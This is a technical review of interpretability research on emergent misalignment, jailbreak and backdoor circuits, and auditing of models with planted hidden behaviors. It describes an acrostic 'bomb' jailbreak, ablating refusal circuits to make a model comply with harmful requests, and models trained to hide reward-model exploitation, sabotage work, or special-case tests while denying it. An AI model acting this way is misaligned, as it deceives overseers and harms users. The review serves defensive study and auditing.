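The SAE had only 256 latents, compared with 2.1 million in OpenAI's, so the last row is weak evidence about the toxic persona latent. The top-down detector usually raised the alarm at the same checkpoint where the bad behavior crossed the threshold, and did so earlier in only 4 of 24 dangerous runs. It missed every dangerous checkpoint when the researchers applied it to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without refitting. OpenAI's latent gave a different kind of early warning, at 5% bad data. Neither study tested whether a trait direction would give that warning too.

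### Removing directions during training

Subtracting a direction after training often works less well than adding it. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports this for a latent from a dictionary that covers both the original and the fine-tuned model. Adding the latent's direction to the original model strongly induced misalignment, while subtracting it from the fine-tuned model reduced misalignment but had a weaker effect. Intervening during training may therefore work better.

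Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the main test of this idea with discovered directions. A person interprets candidate directions from an SAE or principal component analysis (PCA) and picks out the unwanted ones, much as in SHIFT. During fine-tuning, the researchers remove those directions from the activations with the projection formula above. Nothing along the removed directions reaches later layers, so strengthening them does not reduce the training loss. After fine-tuning, the researchers test the model without the projection.

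According to Drake and Eberstadt, this reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The tenfold reduction came from directions found with PCA, a form of automated discovery that needs little compute, so it did not depend on SAEs.

The obvious baseline is to stop training sooner. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In the seven training runs where misalignment appeared, the last safe checkpoint had learned 93% of the task on average, with a low of 75%. They could not access GPT-4o's checkpoints, but training it with a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. Only 2 of the 12 open models they tested became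 misaligned consistently. However, insecure code is a weak trigger in smaller models, and other researchers have produced high rates of misalignment in 14-billion-parameter models by training them on bad advice.

Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that concept ablation offers a better balance between task performance and misalignment on the two models where Casademunt and colleagues tested it. They object that it requires a separate SAE for each model and people to interpret the latents. The PCA version doesn't need an SAE, but people still have to interpret its components. Early stopping needs neither an SAE nor human interpretation, only tests of the saved checkpoints.

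The result depends on how researchers remove the direction. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a multiple of the misalignment direction throughout training on bad medical advice, instead of projecting the direction out. The share of misaligned answers from a 7-billion-parameter model rose from about 24% to 50%. A toy case shows how this can happen. If the training data favor a value of 3 along the direction and researchers always subtract 2, the weights have to produce 5. When the subtraction stops, the 5 remains. Projection doesn't push the weights to compensate in this way, because it sets any value they produce to zero.

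But projecting out a subspace can also remove the narrow behavior a model is being trained on. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf ran a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on identical answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The main differences in activations gave a small subspace for each topic. Projecting the subspace out during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while projecting out a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice in its training data, and its score on that task fell from 0.90 to zero, although it could still learn a harmless task. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning eliminated just 36% of the misalignment.

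Few developers want a model that gives bad advice, but keeping the narrow behavior is a useful test of precision. In *BLOCK-EM*, the strongest test of SAE latents as a remedy so far, most of it survived. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a search like OpenAI's to find 20 latents in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They then fine-tuned the original model with an extra penalty. For latents that promote misalignment, the loss became

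ordinary loss + λ × sum of max(0, z − z₀)²,

where z is a latent's activity in the model during training, z₀ is its activity in the original, and λ sets the strength. The penalty is zero unless training pushes a latent above its original level. For latents that protect against misalignment, the penalty applies to decreases instead.

After ordinary fine-tuning on bad financial advice, 40% of the model's answers were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21% with almost no loss of coherence. A very strong penalty reduced it to 2.8% but left 12% of the answers incoherent. Ustaomeroglu and Qu avoided most of this incoherence by training only the layers up to the one with the penalty. Penalizing the same 20 latents also worked for other kinds of bad training data. Averaged over six domains, it cut misalignment by 93%, with a 4% loss on the narrow task and 2.7 percentage points more incoherent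 answers. Penalizing random latents had no such effect, and choosing latents only by how much they had changed worked less well than also using the steering test.

The method also gave a better balance between safety and task performance than four simpler defenses:

- inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behavior explicitly in the training prompts
- adding a steering vector for the unwanted trait during training
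- steering the finished model
- penalizing any change in the model's output probabilities

This is among the clearest cases in which SAE latents have beaten simpler methods on a safety task, but the comparison omits a strong competitor. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) had tested five defenses, including three of these four, and got the best overall results by mixing selected examples from a general instruction dataset into the training data. *BLOCK-EM* doesn't compare its method with that defense, early stopping or concept ablation. Results from separate studies can't substitute for a direct comparison because, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes, the same answers can yield very different misalignment rates under different judges or thresholds.

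Misalignment gradually returned when training ran for several epochs (passes through the training data), even with a strong penalty. Freezing the later layers did not prevent this. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched again, they found new latents in the same layer that could steer the model toward misalignment. Penalizing these along with the original 20 kept misalignment lower.

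## Circuits behind jailbreaks, backdoors and hidden goals

The searches for the causes of emergent misalignment looked for latents and directions that matter across many answers, whereas an attribution graph traces how a model arrives at one word of one answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses such graphs mainly to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was Anthropic's lightweight public model at the time. Several of its case studies concern failures that matter for safety.

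### How researchers build an attribution graph

Neurons are hard to interpret, so the researchers first build a more readable copy of the model. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that takes the MLP layers' inputs and reproduces their outputs. Its latents can therefore replace the MLP neurons. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents.

1. Run the model on one prompt and replace its MLP neurons with the latents. Keep the attention patterns (how much each token draws on earlier ones) as they were in the original model. Wherever the latents fail to reproduce the MLP output, add an error term.
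2. Choose an output token, and compute how much each active latent contributed to it and to other latents.
3. Prune the latents and connections that contributed little.
4. Read the texts on which the remaining latents are most active, label them, and group those with related meanings and similar roles.
5. Suppress or boost a group in the original model, and check whether the other groups and the answer change as the graph predicts.

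The second and third steps are simple arithmetic. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces ordinary MLP neurons and measures a neuron's contribution as its activation times the gradient of the output, where the output is the sum of the logits of the five most likely tokens. It keeps a neuron that contributes more than 0.5% of that sum. If the logits add up to 80, the cutoff is 0.4. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 contributes 0.6 and is kept, while one with an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.05 contributes 0.25 and is dropped.

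The usual example is the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph for "Austin", latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for "capital" to promote "Austin". A direct path also runs from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas group and activated California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

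The fifth step is essential because the graph describes the readable copy, which only approximates the model. Some of these checks are weaker than they look because the researchers hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer match the graph. The researchers give most weight to changes in the model's answer, which are not guaranteed to match.

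### A jailbreak, a hallucination and a hidden goal

The jailbreak prompt contained four harmless words whose initials spelled "bomb", with instructions to put the letters together and explain how to make one. The model wrote "BOMB" and a sentence of instructions before declining to continue. According to the graph, separate groups of latents each supplied part of the word, and nothing combined them into the concept of a bomb. The next few words came mostly from copying and grammar. Latents for requests to make a bomb became strongly active only after the model had written "To make a bomb".

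To check this, the researchers activated one of those latents on the word "BOMB" at ten times its later level, and the model could then refuse immediately. Latents for bombs in general raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most. The graph also linked the eventual refusal to the start of a new sentence, so the researchers told the model not to use punctuation, which made the jailbreak somewhat more effective.

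The researchers already knew that the jailbreak worked, and they could compare it with the model's refusal of a direct question. The graph only partly explained the jailbreak. When the researchers switched off the latents for new sentences, the model kept complying only if they also let its attention patterns change. The mechanism therefore depends on attention, which the graph treats as fixed. A graph of active latents also can't explain why the refusal latents stayed inactive.

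When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model in the hallucination study replied that it had no record of him. In the graph, a group of "can't answer" latents is active by default in conversations with a user, and latents for familiar people and topics suppress it. Michael Jordan's name suppresses the group, and the model answers "Basketball". The same circuit may explain a real mistake. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Some latents for familiar names were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, so Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the default reply.

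Boosting the latents for known answers made the model name a random sport for Batkin, sometimes chess. Suppressing them in the Karpathy prompt eventually made it decline to answer. But boosting the latents for unknown names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the latents' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They knew beforehand that the Karpathy answer was wrong, and earlier researchers had already used SAEs to find latents for known and unknown names. The graph added the connections between these latents. The study did not turn these findings into a hallucination detector, for which a linear probe would be the obvious baseline.

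For the hidden-goal study, Marks and colleagues had trained a model to exploit the known biases of reward models and to hide this when asked. The training text included invented documents about these biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million latents on pretraining text that included those documents but no chat transcripts. One latent responded almost exclusively to descriptions of the biases, yet it was also active in all 100 short messages that the researchers formatted as chats with an assistant, compared with one of the 100 without that formatting.

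The graphs linked this latent and several related ones to the model's odd habits. Suppressing these latents cut the probability that the model would follow a poem with a verse about the poem from about 48% to 12%. After a question about law schools, the share of replies that urged the user to call emergency services fell from 42% to 6%, and the share that urged the user to vote fell from 56% to zero. But in the case of the model's preference for chocolate, most of the push toward the word "chocolate" came from ordinary cooking latents, so training had apparently also built in that habit separately.

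The researchers knew which concept to look for because they knew the model's goal, its biases and the documents used to teach it both, whereas an auditor wouldn't know any of this. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that auditors inspect whatever is always active when a model plays the assistant, which doesn't require guessing the goal. Only audits by people who don't know what was planted in the model can test that suggestion.

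In another case, a black-box test gave much of the same evidence as the graph. A user gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation that was too hard for it and suggested an answer. The graph indicated that the model worked backward from the suggested answer to invent an intermediate step. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's written reasoning consistently changed to match, which anyone can test without access to the model's internals.

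### Success rate and reading time

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the published cases, which are successes, explain only a small fraction of what the model computes. When the method works, a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. Follow-up experiments can take longer.

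They also warn that the method would very likely miss important mechanisms in a safety audit, so finding nothing would be weak evidence of safety. If 10% of models contained a dangerous mechanism and graphs revealed it in a quarter of those models, finding nothing would lower the chance that a model contains the mechanism only from 10% to 7.7%.

Language models now do much of the labeling. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had GPT-5 mini describe each latent and sort the descriptions into groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 latents and about 60 cents for one with 585. They compared the results with human groupings of 15 graphs from Gemma-2-2B. In one test, a language model read a group's description and picked which one of ten latents belonged to the group. It was right 67% of the time for human groups and 81% to 83%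 for automatic groups of similar size. This test favors the automatic method, which forms its groups from the same kind of descriptions. When the language model had to pick out matching texts instead, both kinds of group scored about 82%.

The automatic method found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. So a task that took one to two hours now costs cents, at least for simple prompts in a small model. In arithmetic, though, the method's labels were too coarse to capture steps that researchers already knew about. People also still have to decide which graphs matter. Patel and colleagues labeled 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, used a second language model to narrow them down to ten, and found two worth presenting. In one, latents for rivers were active before the text had mentioned water, which suggests that the model was planning ahead.

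Arora and colleagues group neurons by which words in the prompt activate them and which outputs they promote. On the state-capital task, their automatic descriptions predicted the neurons' effects on the output better than human labels did (average correlation 0.81 versus 0.65), and predicted which words activate the neurons about as well. The method also found groups of neurons behind a jailbreak that makes Llama 3.1 8B give harmful medical advice, and the researchers could use these groups to steer the model.

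The fifth step is still needed when labels are automatic. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) includes a useful control for it, which compares changing a labeled group of latents with changing equally influential latents chosen without regard to their labels. If both changes have the same effect, the label doesn't explain that effect.

### Ablating a jailbreak circuit

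Some researchers have tried to use circuits directly as defenses. Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, studied Llama-2-7B-chat, an older Meta model. They used an algorithm to find near-gibberish strings that make the model begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure, here is". They then searched the model's 1.6 million connections for the circuit that produces that opening.

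Attribution patching on connections failed to find a small circuit that reproduced the behavior. Subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to adjust a mask on every connection, found one with 5% of the connections. The researchers switched off this circuit while the model generated its first token, then let the intact model finish the answer.

| First token | Refusals, hacking and theft | Refusals, general harmful requests |
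|---|---|---|
| Random token | 28% | 30% |
| From the model without the circuit for one answer token | 36% | 54% |
| From the model without the circuit for three answer tokens | 48% | 80% |

Mehrbod and colleagues report that ablation reduced the success of attacks by up to 80%. But inserting a random token made the model refuse 30% of the prompts behind that 80% figure, so finding the circuit added 50 percentage points on those prompts and 20 on the hacking prompts. With 50 test prompts, these figures are also imprecise.

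Despite its title, the study did not build or score a detector, or try a linear probe. It also did not measure how often the ablated model refuses harmless requests. This is a serious omission, because without the circuit the model almost always collapsed to the same output, and it wrote nonsense if the circuit stayed off for the whole answer. Starting every answer with "I cannot" might raise refusals just as much, and either method would be useless if it also blocked ordinary questions. A filter for improbable text is another natural baseline, since the attacks relied on gibberish.

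### Locating backdoors and refusals with SafeSeek

In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) also learn masks, but for neurons and attention heads instead of connections. They planted three backdoors in each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, then searched for the parts responsible. The search penalizes masks that leave the model responding to the trigger, change its answers to ordinary prompts, or remove many parts. It uses 100 examples and takes about half an hour.

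Removing between 0.08% and 0.42% of the neurons had the following effect on how often the backdoors worked:

| Backdoor | Model | Same kind of data | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nonsense phrase causes a refusal | Llama | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0.4% |
| | Qwen | 98.8% → 1.2% | 99.6% → 5.5% |
| The letters "cf" cause harmful answers | Llama | 90.6% → 5.5% | 96.1% → 5.5% |
| | Qwen | 85.6% → 6.3% | 89.5% → 6.3% |
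| A poetic style causes wrong news labels | Llama | 100% → 15.2% | 100% → 30.1% |
| | Qwen | 100% → 10.9% | 100% → 6.6% |

Removing the backdoors left general abilities mostly intact. After the refusal backdoor was removed, Llama's score on a school mathematics test fell from 72.5% to 72.0%. The backdoor triggered by poetry was the hardest to remove, and it is the most realistic of the three because no fixed word reveals it.

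Like the other circuit searches, this one needs examples of a known problem, here prompts with the trigger. A developer who knows the trigger can instead use LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that is much simpler and takes little compute. Yu and colleagues used LoRA as their baseline for repairing the refusal backdoor through training. It reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero in both models, as did training only the discovered circuit. The two repaired versions of Llama scored 68.8% and 68.4% on the mathematics test. *SafeSeek* presents changing few parameters as an advantage, but LoRA is also designed to train few parameters, and it doesn't require a search for the circuit.

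The same method located the attention heads and neurons behind Llama's refusals. Without them (3.03% of its heads and 0.79% of its neurons), the model complied with 96.9% of harmful requests, up from 0.8%. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 69.7% to 64.2%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this would help an attacker who has the model's weights.

A defender can use the circuit to protect refusals while training the model to be more helpful. In Llama, ordinary LoRA training lowered the share of harmless responses to a set of dangerous requests from 94.5% to 89.8%, while circuit-aware training kept it at 93.8%. In Qwen, the share fell from 100% to 97.6% with ordinary LoRA and to 99.2% with the circuit-aware version. This is a modest advantage over a real baseline, but Yu and colleagues did not test a linear probe or try mixing some refusals into the new training data. Mixing in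 refusals is similar to the remedy that Kaczér and colleagues found worked best against emergent misalignment.

### Checking only one exact output

The usual measure of backdoor removal is the attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts that still produce the planted output. This rate can fall to zero because the model no longer works. When Yu and colleagues left one training technique out of their search, the refusal backdoor's success rate was zero, but the model also scored zero in mathematics.

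The rate can also fall because the model changes its wording. A 2026 replication examined a method by Yu et al. that finds the attention heads behind a backdoor, then either switches them off or subtracts a steering vector built from their activations. In the replication, a trigger made the model answer "I am sorry. I can not help with that." With those heads switched off, Llama-2-7B-Chat sometimes answered "We are sorry" instead, and the standard measure counted this as removing the backdoor.

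The replication used a language model to judge whether each answer was good, and it calculated the remaining effect of the backdoor as

1 − (good answers after removal / good answers expected without the trigger).

With the steering vector, Llama gave good answers to 30.5% of triggered prompts, compared with a normal rate of 65.6%. The trigger still spoiled 54% of the answers that should have been good.

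| Model and method | Apparent reduction | Reduction by the stricter measure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, steering vector | 95% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, steering vector | 75% | 28% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, ablating heads | 30% | 1% |

The last row uses a different measure, the share of triggered prompts that the model no longer refuses. The best layer for subtracting the vector also depended on the measure. In Llama, layer 20 was best by attack success rate, but layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers. Ablating heads made the models refuse some harmless prompts that had no trigger, and this began before the backdoor weakened or at the same point.

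*SafeSeek* is less open to this criticism because it also reports general test scores and the word overlap between the model's answers and reference answers. For Llama's refusal backdoor, this overlap rose from 2.9% to 52.7% on triggered prompts. Word overlap is still a rough measure of answer quality.

### When faithfulness favors the worse circuit

Developers also need a way to choose between circuits, because a search can return a different one each time it runs. The standard measure is faithfulness, which is how close the output stays to the full model's when researchers replace everything outside the circuit. They often measure this with KL divergence, as ACDC does. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this score picks the better circuit. They ran four discovery methods 30 times each on four language tasks, then compared circuits of equal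 size from the same method. They counted a circuit as better if it more often gave the full model's answer on new prompts or, for the task of completing a year, if it more often gave a valid year.

| Discovery method | Worse circuit preferred, activations from other prompts | Average loss | Worse circuit preferred, zeros | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching on connections | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
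| The same, with gradients averaged over several points | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% | 11.8 points |

When faithfulness chose the worse of the two circuits, the loss is the difference in their performance on new prompts. With replacements from other prompts, such mistakes were common, but the loss was usually small. With zeros, mistakes were more frequent and the loss was sometimes large. Part of that increase is to be expected, because the test on new prompts always used replacements from other prompts, even when the score used zeros.

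Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the replacements, which feed circuits unusual inputs and can favor a circuit that happens to work on those inputs. They selected 100 persistent errors and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. In 96 of the 100 cases, the better circuit then received the better score.

Faithfulness and the test on new prompts would sometimes rank circuits differently even without this problem. Suppose the full model gives the right answer a probability of 55% and the wrong one 45%. A circuit that gives the right answer 49% has a KL divergence of only 0.007 from the full model, but its top answer changes. A circuit that gives the right answer 80% keeps the same top answer, but its divergence is 0.159. The first circuit scores better on faithfulness, and the second scores better on the test on new prompts. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge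 that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the mechanism the model uses.

The experiments used GPT-2 small and an even smaller model, and none of the tasks involved safety. However, the jailbreak study combined subnetwork probing with zero ablation, which switches parts of a model off by setting them to zero. That pairing had the largest average loss in the table, and *SafeSeek* also uses zero ablation. A developer who relied on faithfulness to choose which circuit to remove or protect could discard a better candidate without noticing. Comparing how the candidates behave on new prompts is a simple precaution.

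Faithfulness measures whether a circuit can produce a behavior by itself, but removing a faithful circuit may not remove the behavior, because the rest of the model may be able to produce it too. In *SafeSeek*, removing 0.42% of Llama's neurons disabled the refusal backdoor, while the circuit that reproduced the backdoor by itself contained 1.7% of them.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) studied how backup components complicate the search for circuits. In GPT-2 small's circuit for the John-and-Mary task, some heads take over when the main ones stop working. Ordinary patching therefore gave the main heads a score of 0.14 and the backups 0.74. When the researchers prevented later components from compensating, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

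They propose two further measures for a circuit. The first is how much of the behavior disappears when the circuit is turned off, and the second subtracts the average damage to other tasks from that. Their search method beat attribution patching on both measures across five tasks, in models with up to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were ordinary ones such as addition and grammar, so nobody yet knows whether the advantage extends to backdoors, where any backup mechanism that survived would keep the trigger working.

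## Uncovering hidden behaviors in test models

Researchers test auditing methods with games in which one group plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, the flaw was a hidden goal of exploiting 52 invented biases of reward models. Lindsey and colleagues also studied this goal with attribution graphs. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the game's four teams found the goal, and *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) adds that tens of hours of work did not guarantee success.

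Marks, who helped run the game, later listed it among the cases where a simple baseline had done well, in this case semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by meaning instead of exact words. He concluded mainly that people need interpretability less often than he had thought, because training data is easier to understand without it. Developers can use this baseline, but outside auditors usually can't because they don't have access to the training data.

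### Automated auditing agents

A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic presented AI agents that can repeatedly audit a model from the same starting point. An investigator agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools won the auditing game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

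Another agent held hundreds of conversations with each test model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviors. It produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review.

Anthropic named interpretability tools and semantic search as the keys to winning the game. This supports using interpretability in audits, but semantic search doesn't need the model's internals, and the evidence comes from a single target model, which the researchers had also used to develop the agent.

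### The AuditBench models

AuditBench has 56 test models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, appear in nearly every conversation. Others depend on the context. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another subtly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions.

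The researchers planted each behavior in two ways:

- **Transcripts:** the model trained on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behavior, along with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Documents:** the model trained on 40,000 invented texts about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behavior.

A test model's training data affects how much an auditor can learn by questioning it. Training documents describe the model's behavior, while transcripts only show examples of it. Before any training against confession, Sheshadri and colleagues got document-trained models to confess on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for transcript-trained models.

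They then trained the models to stop confessing. An automated system got a model playing PRISM-4 to confess, and another model rewrote the confessions to remove anything revealing. In the milder version, the target models learned to imitate the rewritten answers. In the stronger version, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), training also penalized the original confessions. Combining 14 behaviors, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gives 56 models.

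The investigator in these tests is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the target model and give it instructions, and in each test it gets at most one other kind of tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if a language model judges that any of them describes the planted behavior. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of target model and tool, or 896 times per tool. Allowing ten guesses makes the test lenient, since a real auditor would have to work out which guess was right.

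### Success rates

The three best tools were all black-box methods. They make the target write something other than an ordinary answer, and a helper model supplies many different prompts.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Target continues raw text, with varied prompts from a helper | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
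| Target finishes an answer from a chosen opening, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tool for testing models in conversation | 30.9% |
| Steering the target toward honesty | 22.3% |

The model that favors Anthropic researchers behaves normally unless a user mentions working at Anthropic, so ordinary chat rarely reveals the favoritism. One tool made the model write the user's messages, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool and a helper, the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one. Both versions had the milder training against confession. None of the white-box tools helped with this behavior.

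Part of the helper's advantage may come from volume, since each call runs 20 or 100 prompts and the results don't count toward the agent's 25,000 tokens. The 13 tool configurations don't include ordinary chat with a helper, which would show how much the unusual formats add. They also don't include a search of the training data, the baseline that did well in the 2025 game.

Only one of the five white-box tools uses automated discovery:

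| White-box tool | How it works | Automated discovery? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Lists the most active latents on 50 general prompts | Yes | Little benefit on any group of models |
| Activation oracle | A language model trained to answer questions about activations describes them in words | No | Beat ordinary chat on 8 of 14 behaviors in the easiest group |
| Steering toward confession | Adds a vector computed from openings that invite a confession | No | Beat ordinary chat on 8 of 14 behaviors in the easiest group |
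| Steering toward honesty | Adds a vector computed from an honest and a dishonest answer | No | Worse than ordinary chat |
| Logit lens | Applies the model's final output step to activations from an earlier layer | No | Little benefit on any group of models |

Like automated discovery, an activation oracle has the advantage that nobody has to name a concept in advance. But it describes the activations without isolating the parts or directions that cause a behavior.

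The average effect of the white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| How the behavior was planted | Training against confession | Average effect of adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points (from 40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Documents | Stronger (KTO) | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Transcripts | Stronger (KTO) | −3.8 points |

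The gain in the first row can't be credited to automated discovery, since the SAE contributed little to it. Even on those models, the black-box tools did much better. Continuing raw text with a helper succeeded 86.6% of the time on them and 82.6% of the time on the document-trained models with KTO. Its overall average was 58.0%, so it must have succeeded only about 31% of the time on transcript-trained models. On the transcript-trained models with KTO, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

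SAEs did help in one case. A document-trained model with the milder training expressed skepticism about AI regulation, but only when a user discussed specific laws. The agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 with the SAE, whose latents for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. The SAE was still not the best choice, since activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs and two of the black-box tools with a helper succeeded in 15.

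AuditBench also tested a fairly basic use of SAEs. Goodfire had trained the SAE on the original Llama model, so it may have missed what the later training added, like the SAEs in EleutherAI's anomaly detectors. The tool listed the most active latents, whereas OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment ranked latents by how much their activity had changed. A latent that is always active in a chat can rank high on the tool's list even if it is unrelated to the planted behavior.

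### Why good evidence often failed to help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent by checking whether its output contained strong evidence of the planted behavior. Some tools that did well on this check did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

One problem is that the agent used the tools too little or used them badly. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the target continue raw text, it never did. This tool reliably exposed certain behaviors in the document-trained models when a helper wrote the prompts, but without the helper the agent found those behaviors only about 15% of the time. When the agent could choose the opening words of an answer, it often chose words the target would probably have written anyway.

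Another is that the agent followed misleading evidence. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults. Petri's reports, designed mainly to catch sabotage, had a similar effect. When the agent read these reports, it questioned the target about a third as often as when it used ordinary chat. It found a model's habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but the model's concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

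The agent also failed to turn relevant evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given tests. The SAE found latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which pointed to the right area. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating. The same thing happened with black-box evidence when Petri's reports described a model growing steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

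This last problem matters most for the argument that SAEs are good at suggesting hypotheses. A list of latents is useful only if the investigator can work out what behavior would produce it. A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might do so more often, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. But a stronger agent would presumably also write better prompts for the black-box tools, so the ranking of the tools might not change.

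A tool's result can depend heavily on how well researchers build it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) computed a new honesty vector from a different set of contrasting examples and applied it in a more controlled way. The success rate on the document-trained models was 83% to 91%, compared with 35% to 39% for the original honesty tool and 42% to 44% without steering. A top-down method therefore matched the best black-box tool on the same kind of model. Nobody has reported a comparable improvement for the SAE tool, but the honesty result suggests that one is still possible despite a single weak score.

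Evidence can also get lost in an audit that doesn't use a model's internals. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 conversations, and its overall report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. But a researcher who read the highest-scoring conversations correctly identified all five models within two hours.

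The agent had correctly flagged sabotage in almost all of the individual conversations where it occurred, but its summary buried those flags among many signs of ordinary erratic behavior. The audit lacked a careful reading of the evidence it had already collected, and a white-box tool would not have provided one.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A developer who audits a fine-tuned model usually has the earlier version too. Comparing the two narrows the search to what changed. Researchers call this model diffing, and OpenAI used a simple form of it to find the toxic persona latent.

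*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, describes SAEs designed to compare an original model with its fine-tuned version. Researchers can train an SAE directly on the difference between the two models' activations. They can also take an SAE trained on the original model and keep training it in stages, first on the original model with the fine-tuning data, then on the fine-tuned model with the original data, and finally on the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning data. Changing the model and the data separately helps separate latents that changed because of the fine-tuning from those that changed because the text was different.

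The obvious baseline is to have a language model describe how the two models differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that an improved version of this baseline performed about as well as an SAE-based method and tended to describe differences in behavior more abstractly. An auditor who wants to know whether a model has become more deferential may find abstract descriptions more useful than a list of topics and phrases.

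**Comparing output scores.** Diff Mining, the method from Kocher and colleagues, uses only the two models' logits. For a token v after a text x, it computes

Δ = fine-tuned model's logit for v − original model's logit for v.

Suppose both models continue "The train to" with "London", but fine-tuning has raised the logit for "chocolate" from −2 to 1. The model's answer looks unchanged, but Δ for "chocolate" is 3. Diff Mining calculates Δ at the first 30 tokens of about 1,000 ordinary web texts. It records the 100 tokens with the largest increases at each position, then lists the tokens it recorded most often.

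The white-box method used for comparison averages the difference between the models' activations, translates the average into tokens, and also uses it for steering. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which an agent using activation differences identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than prompting did. A larger share of Diff Mining's tokens related to the fine-tuning than the white-box method's did, and a GPT-5 agent that received Diff Mining's tokens identified the subject more accurately. Diff Mining's advantage held at every tested mix of fine-tuning data and unrelated text.

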